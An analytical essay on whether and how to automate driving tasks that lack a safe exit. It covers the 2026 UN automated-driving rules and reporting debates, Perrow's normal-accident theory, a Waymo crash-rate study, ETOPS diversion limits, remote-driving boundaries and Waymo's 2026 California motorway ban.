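The UN rules of 2026 leave much of this judgement to the manufacturer and its assessor. A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted them. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session notes published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

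A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is free from unreasonable risk. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, the January draft of the global regulation required the manufacturer to validate the car through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, in addition to making a safety case. The manufacturer also had to run a safety management system, with internal and external audits, and keep monitoring its cars after they went on sale. The draft set no numerical limits on performance.

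This flexibility prevents a manufacturer from tuning its car to pass one published test, and it lets the same rules apply to a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that the draft gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so testing might have no defined end. It also found the rules on simulation too prescriptive because they sometimes covered the qualifications of individual staff.

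The complaint about benchmarks seems fair, and stating a failure rate for a fallback would partly address it. A manufacturer that claimed fewer than one failure in 1,000 would know it needed about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the assessor could concentrate on what those trials left out.

Amendments to the global regulation proposed on 10 June would help the assessor with that. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would have to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. They would also have to describe how each automated feature responds to failures, whether by fallback, redundancy or the removal of functions.

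Assessors can also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in April that the choice of test scenarios should depend on the feature, its operating domain and the safety case. The tests may be run in a simulator if it is suitable for them.

Choosing test scenarios from the safety case is efficient, but the tests may then miss hazards that the manufacturer overlooked. An assessor could reduce this risk by taking some scenarios from other companies' recalls, such as those for floodwater and smoke, and not announcing those scenarios in advance.

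The evidence from real incidents depends on what the car records. Another amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If the start of a fallback counted as the event, the images would cover most of an eight-second stop in the lane, but less than a sixth of the 45-second manoeuvre to the shoulder. Investigators would have to reconstruct the rest from other data.

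### What manufacturers have to report

After approval, manufacturers must report certain events to the authorities. The Alliance argued that the draft's thresholds were too broad. An injury needing "medical attention" might include one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, and a car might need towing after a light knock only because the knock had damaged a sensor. The Alliance asked for thresholds that match the existing US crash-reporting rules, so that companies don't have to report the same event twice.

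Avoiding duplicate reports is sensible, but crash reports aren't enough to judge a fallback because they leave out incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Other proposals would narrow what manufacturers report about performance problems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE suggested counting a problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. This would filter out trivial faults, but a fallback may be used too rarely to estimate how often it fails. A fallback that has worked 60 times out of 60 could still have a failure rate of nearly 5%.

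A separate proposal would remove two items from the guidance's list of failures to meet the driving requirements: collisions, and departures from the remote intervention described in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the reasons are that neither is a requirement under the relevant paragraph and that manufacturers must report collisions anyway. The second reason doesn't cover remote intervention, and a regulator would want to know if cars waited twenty minutes for help that should arrive within one minute according to the safety case.

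### Whether a stop in an unsafe place counts

Manufacturers must also report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted in its April proposal that this duty doesn't cover stops in unsafe places or conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop.

Under this reading, a car could force several drivers to brake hard as it crossed to the shoulder, and its manufacturer would have no failed fallback to report. A collision might still be reportable under another heading. Regulators would learn something about s, the share of fallbacks that reach the end state, but not about the risk r or the time T after the car reaches it.

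SAE does have a point about the missing definition. Without a definition, one company might report every stop in a lane while another reported only those on motorways, and nobody could compare their reports.

The text adopted in June doesn't seem to have settled the matter. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it consists of a draft circulated in April and later amendments. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of those amendments mentions changes to fallback requirements and data recording but no definition of an unsafe place. The working group's status report, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three proposals the group had accepted since January, and SAE's isn't one of them. But SAE was describing what the regulation already said, so setting its proposal aside wouldn't create a duty to report. SAE's reading probably still holds, depending on the exact wording of the reporting annex.

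The guidance can't close the gap by itself because, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, it is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations. Regulators could instead avoid the word "unsafe" and require manufacturers to record, for every fallback, whether the car stopped in a live lane, on a shoulder or off the road, how long it stayed there, and whether anyone had to brake or steer to avoid it. Cars already have most of this information, and a reviewer could use it directly in the formula.

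*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls for refining the rules as the technology matures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the follow-up working group is scheduled to discuss the safety-case provisions and in-service reporting at its first session, in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

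## Deciding whether to automate when no graceful exit exists

A reviewer may find that part of a task has no acceptable end state. Suppose the motorway car's route includes a 3-kilometre tunnel with no shoulder or emergency bays. At 20 metres per second, the car takes 150 seconds to drive through it. If its software can no longer interpret the road during that time, the car can only stop in a lane, with traffic arriving behind it. Tests can help estimate how often this would happen, but someone still has to decide whether to send the car into the tunnel.

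### The strict rule

The strictest answer is that nobody should automate a task unless the system can reach a safe state from every point in it.

One argument for this rule is that untested situations are certain to occur. If a car meets one every million kilometres, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day will meet one every five days. If 1% of that driving is in tunnels like this one, the fleet will meet one inside a tunnel about every 16 months.

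Some harms are permanent. A company can refund a wrong charge or repair a dented car, and then improve the software, but it can't undo a death.

The rule also works without probabilities, which nobody can estimate reliably for situations that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge gave similar advice for processes that can fail within seconds, and Kröger and Brettin suggested keeping cars to places where they can make an acceptable stop.

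### Perrow's case for giving up some technologies

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He classified systems by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways designers didn't intend and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to pause or improvise.

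Perrow argued that if a system has both complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called this a "normal" accident because it follows from how the system is built, even if it rarely happens. Extra safety devices may not prevent it, since each one adds more interactions. Better management may not prevent it either, because complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires people who follow central instructions at once, and an organisation can't fully have both.

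Perrow then compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with what would be lost by doing without it. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted some marine transport and genetic engineering, and kept but improved chemical plants, air travel and road traffic.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations do manage both. On aircraft carriers, they found that routine work followed a strict hierarchy, but in busy periods the people with the most relevant knowledge made the decisions, whatever their rank. Scott Sagan tested both views on near-accidents with US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow. The carrier evidence is also a weaker challenge to the strict rule than it looks, because carriers have an exit. The deck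 crew can wave off an aircraft that is about to land badly, and it goes round again. The crews' skill at using this exit doesn't show that they could manage without one.

Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow's two properties, complexity and coupling, are poorly defined and that Perrow's theory explains only a small share of accidents. Perrow accepted that most accidents begin with ordinary component failures. A developer therefore can't decide whether to automate a system just by scoring it on those two properties.

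Other critics point out that people who give up nuclear power still need electricity, and that air pollution from coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have. Perrow considered the cost of alternatives, but his conclusion about nuclear power depends on how much weight he gave to a rare catastrophe.

In 2009, Nancy Leveson and colleagues gave the reply most useful to engineers. They argued that complexity and coupling are partly design choices, so engineers can often change a system instead of abandoning it.

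### People without an exit, and partial exits

A human driver whose engine dies in the tunnel also has nowhere good to stop, yet people are still allowed to drive through tunnels. The strict rule can therefore hold automation to a standard that people don't meet.

But if the engine is fine and the software can't handle an object in the road, a person in the same place could probably slow down, steer round it and drive out. Smith's test is whether a perfectly working driving system in the same spot would also have to stop in the lane. If it would, the comparison with people is fair. If it could drive on, the automation is the reason there is no exit. Cars that share software may also all stop at the same object, whereas human drivers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

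Some exits are also better than others, and none works every time. A car that can't reach the service area may still reach the shoulder. If regulators applied the rule literally, they would have to ban every car from the motorway, because hail or a blocked shoulder can always make an exit temporarily unavailable.

The rule therefore needs a threshold, such as a limit on the harm per hour that a reviewer calculates from the fallback's test results. A threshold gives the developer a reason to call a poor end state acceptable, so someone else should decide before testing starts which end states are acceptable on each type of road.

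### Lower average harm and the robotaxi crash study

A harder objection to answer is that automation may reduce harm overall even if it sometimes has no graceful exit. If automated cars crash less often than human drivers do, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published the study in July 2026 as a preprint that had not yet been through a journal's peer review.

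The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even slight contacts, while people leave many crashes unreported. The researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, disregarding the cost of the sensors. They started with 977 incidents from all companies and kept 736, after removing those on private property, those under manual control, those that weren't really crashes and two with incomplete descriptions. They judged 159 of these to be reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

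| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 50 million miles | 222 billion miles |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The judgements were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as a crash for Waymo. The injury figures are more biased in Waymo's favour, because nearly half of its cars that crashed had nobody inside to injure.

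The gap also varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers had about half as many reported crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may be responsible. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

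On the overall figures, driverless cars avoid about 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a situation with no graceful exit arose once every 100 million miles, it would have to do as much harm as about 280 ordinary crashes to cancel that benefit. One car on a city street could hardly do that much harm, but a fleet that blocked rescue routes after an earthquake might.

This study can't show whether such events are that rare. Even if none happened in the 50 million miles, the true rate could be as high as one per 17 million miles. The same problem applies to fatal crashes. Waymo had none, but human drivers were involved in only about one per 45 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have had no fatal crashes over Waymo's distance about a third of the time.

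Crash counts also leave out bad exits that don't end in a collision. Streetsblog mentions cars that block emergency responders or pass school buses.

Teoh and colleagues also excluded motorways, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. They warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. They also warn that crashing less often than people doesn't make a car "safe", since the human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

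The objection therefore holds for streets like those in the study. But the strict rule is a better guide where a single failure could cause a catastrophe, because good average results in ordinary driving provide almost no information about such a failure.

### Between yes and no

A developer who can't give the car an exit in the tunnel still has five options.

| Option | In the tunnel | Main weakness |
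|---|---|---|
| Exclude the scenario | Plan a route that avoids it | The other route may be more dangerous |
| Shorten the exposure | Check the car before the entrance, and enter only if traffic inside is moving | A problem can still start inside |
| Build an exit | Add an emergency bay every 600 metres | Bays are expensive, and another vehicle may be in one |
| Add redundancy to the end of the task | Duplicate power, steering and sensing, so that the car can finish the 150 seconds | Both copies may misread the same object |
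| Keep a person in control | Have the driver take over before the entrance | The driver may be out of practice |

Without bays, a car that develops a problem at a random point has to drive for another 75 seconds on average to leave the tunnel. A bay every 600 metres cuts the average time to reach a stopping place to 15 seconds. This helps with any problem that leaves the car able to steer and see the wall for a few seconds, including problems nobody has listed.

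Redundancy to the end of the task is what pilots rely on when an engine fails above decision speed.

If the developer keeps a person in control, that person must be driving from the entrance onwards. A driver who is only on standby could get a takeover request halfway through, with nowhere to pull over and no time to work out what is wrong.

### How far an airliner may fly from an airport

Aviation combines several of these options for twin-engine airliners, which can fly on one engine but may lose that one too before they reach a runway. From 1953, US rules generally kept them within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. In 1985, regulators began approving longer times for particular aircraft and airlines, under rules known as ETOPS.

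For example, an aircraft approved for 180 minutes with a single-engine speed of 400 knots can fly up to 1,200 nautical miles from an airport. On a map, the permitted area is a set of overlapping circles around airports, and the planned route has to stay inside them. This area is a recoverable region for engine failure, worked out before departure.

The permitted size of the circles depends on how reliable the engines have been in service. US rules set a maximum rate of in-flight shutdowns across the world fleet, and the maximum is lower for longer diversions. The last column below assumes that the second engine fails independently, at the maximum rate.

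| Diversion time | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing the second engine during the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 |

An aircraft type that flies further from land therefore needs better engines, and the chance of losing the second one doesn't rise.

The cargo hold's fire suppression must also last for the whole diversion plus 15 minutes, and the forecast at the diversion airports must be good enough for a landing. US rules limit when the same mechanic can do the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit, because the same mistake could stop both.

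Engines can still fail together. In 2001, an Air Transat A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. The crew opened a valve that fed fuel from the good side to the leaking side, and both engines stopped. The pilots glided to a runway in the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. Nobody could have predicted this from the rate of single-engine shutdowns.

### Where a remote driver may drive

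*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a boundary of this kind for cars that people drive or guide over a radio link. Some companies and researchers present remote operation as a way to get an automated car through places outside its operating domain, such as roadworks. The car calls an operator, who takes it through and then hands it back to the automation.

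If the connection fails halfway, the operator loses control of the car. The automation then has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre in the surroundings that triggered the request for help.

Under the proposal, people may operate a car remotely only where it can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. This could include places where the automation can't complete the trip but a system built only for this manoeuvre can bring the car to an acceptable stop. Where no system on board can do that, the proposal rules out remote operation as well.

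Braking in a straight line wouldn't normally qualify. In an earlier simulation of an urban road, several members of the team found that if a car lost its connection and braked this way, the car behind would probably hit it, even if it braked no harder than a person would.

Companies currently choose where to allow remote driving mainly by network quality. Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a connection, partly because it depends on masts that the vehicle's manufacturer doesn't control. Under this proposal, a company would need a better manoeuvre, rather than a better network, to earn a larger operating area. This differs from aviation, where an airline can earn a longer diversion time with more reliable engines.

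This is a sound principle, though it may be hard to follow. A system that can stop safely among cones and workers has to interpret much of what the automation could not. Brettin and colleagues accept that their rule limits how far remote operation can extend a car's domain, and that a car may cross the boundary without anyone noticing. They suggest further study of exceptions for rescues, natural disasters and war zones, where leaving a vehicle in place may be more dangerous than moving it.

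### California's motorway ban

Waymo is a useful case of excluding a scenario because it withdrew its driverless cars from motorways more than once in 2026. It had started motorway rides in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that construction and police activity came up at the launch as things that can be different on motorways. Both hazards were therefore known before they caused trouble.

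The table's events up to June come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November dates come from Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
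| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day |
| June | Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, began updating their software on 16 June and began returning to motorways on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
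| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways. Waymo suspended motorway rides in all five areas that had them |
| 19 November | Waymo filed two more recalls, for closed motorway lanes and for junctions where a person directs traffic |

News reports give a later date for the return to motorways than the recall filing does. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), for example, dates the return in Phoenix to 29 July. The dates may differ because the cars went back to motorways before they carried paying passengers there.

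The police vehicles on 6 November were making a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to open a gap in traffic so crews can clear debris or an accident. Hogan was confused by his first one but slowed down and stayed behind the police. According to Freedom Bunker, the Waymo sped past stopped traffic, and several officers had to block its path with their cars.

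The cars drove into the closures because no fallback began. Nothing in the public record suggests that they were unable to stop. According to the recall filing, the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. So some cars may have detected the cones and still driven between them. In either case, a better stopping manoeuvre wouldn't have helped, because the software hadn't detected the need for one.

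The case also shows that a company can exclude a scenario only if something reliably identifies it. A map is enough to keep cars off motorways, but to keep them out of construction zones on motorways, the company has to know where every zone is or the car has to recognise one. Waymo improved its handling of closures and then its software, but cars entered construction zones again after each change, and only keeping them off motorways avoided the problem altogether.

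*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV described them as recurrent. The DMV has the better argument, because seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one day in May, as one might expect of cars that share software.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so none of them would have appeared in a crash count. The DMV was still right to act without waiting for a collision, because people were working in those zones and could have been hit.

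The June remedy included more remote assistance for cars already inside a motorway construction zone. Under Brettin and colleagues' rule, this would be acceptable only if a car there could also stop safely without a connection. The filing mentions driving more slowly there but describes no manoeuvre for a lost connection.

The ban has no end date. CBS News reports that Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Its service continues on ordinary streets, and it is testing on motorways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo therefore gave up much less by taking its cars off motorways than it would have by withdrawing them entirely. However, avoiding motorways could change the length and price of a ride, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

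### A decision procedure

These arguments and cases suggest a series of steps for deciding whether to automate.

1. Divide the task into phases, and find any from which the system couldn't reach an acceptable end state after a fault or a misunderstanding.
2. Ask whether a competent person would have an exit in the same phase.
3. Estimate the worst harm from one failure and from the whole fleet failing together.
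4. If that harm would be catastrophic, don't automate the phase unless one of the five options provides an exit. Otherwise, compare the expected harm with that of people doing the same work.
5. Check that whatever enforces the chosen option still works when the system misunderstands its surroundings.
6. Decide before launch what evidence will stop the automation and what evidence will allow it to resume.

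An automated shuttle that carries parcels around a fenced yard at 5 metres per second is an easy case. It can stop within about 6 metres, and a stationary shuttle does no harm almost anywhere in the yard. The exception is a railway siding, which takes the shuttle 3 seconds to cross. A person whose vehicle broke down there would have no graceful exit either and could only get out. The yard's owner can install a signal that holds trains back until the shuttle has left the crossing. Both the signal and the fence work even if the shuttle misreads the scene badly, so the owner can automate the job. If the shuttle ever enters the crossing without permission, the owner should stop using it until engineers have found out why.

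Whether to return driverless cars to California's motorways is a much harder decision. In a construction zone, the shoulder may be closed and people may be working beside the lane. A competent driver would usually slow down and follow the signs, so the lack of a safe exit comes from the automation. One car could kill several workers, and a fleet could repeat the mistake on the same night. That harm is grave, but a large enough reduction in ordinary crashes could probably outweigh it. Nobody can make the comparison yet because the crash study left out motorways.

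Waymo could use the road authority's schedule to keep its cars away from planned closures. This would work even if the cars couldn't recognise cones, but the schedule wouldn't include emergency repairs or traffic breaks. For those, a car would need a more general trigger, such as slowing down whenever all the traffic ahead slows or flashing lights appear across the lanes. The car would sometimes slow unnecessarily, so engineers would also have to measure false alarms.

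Until the trigger works, the reasonable choice is to keep a person driving or supervising on motorways. Supervised cars could also supply the evidence for a return to driverless operation. To show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in which no car entered a closure, covering many layouts and including traffic breaks. Ten test cars that each met three closures a night would need 100 nights, or about 157 if one car entered a closure.
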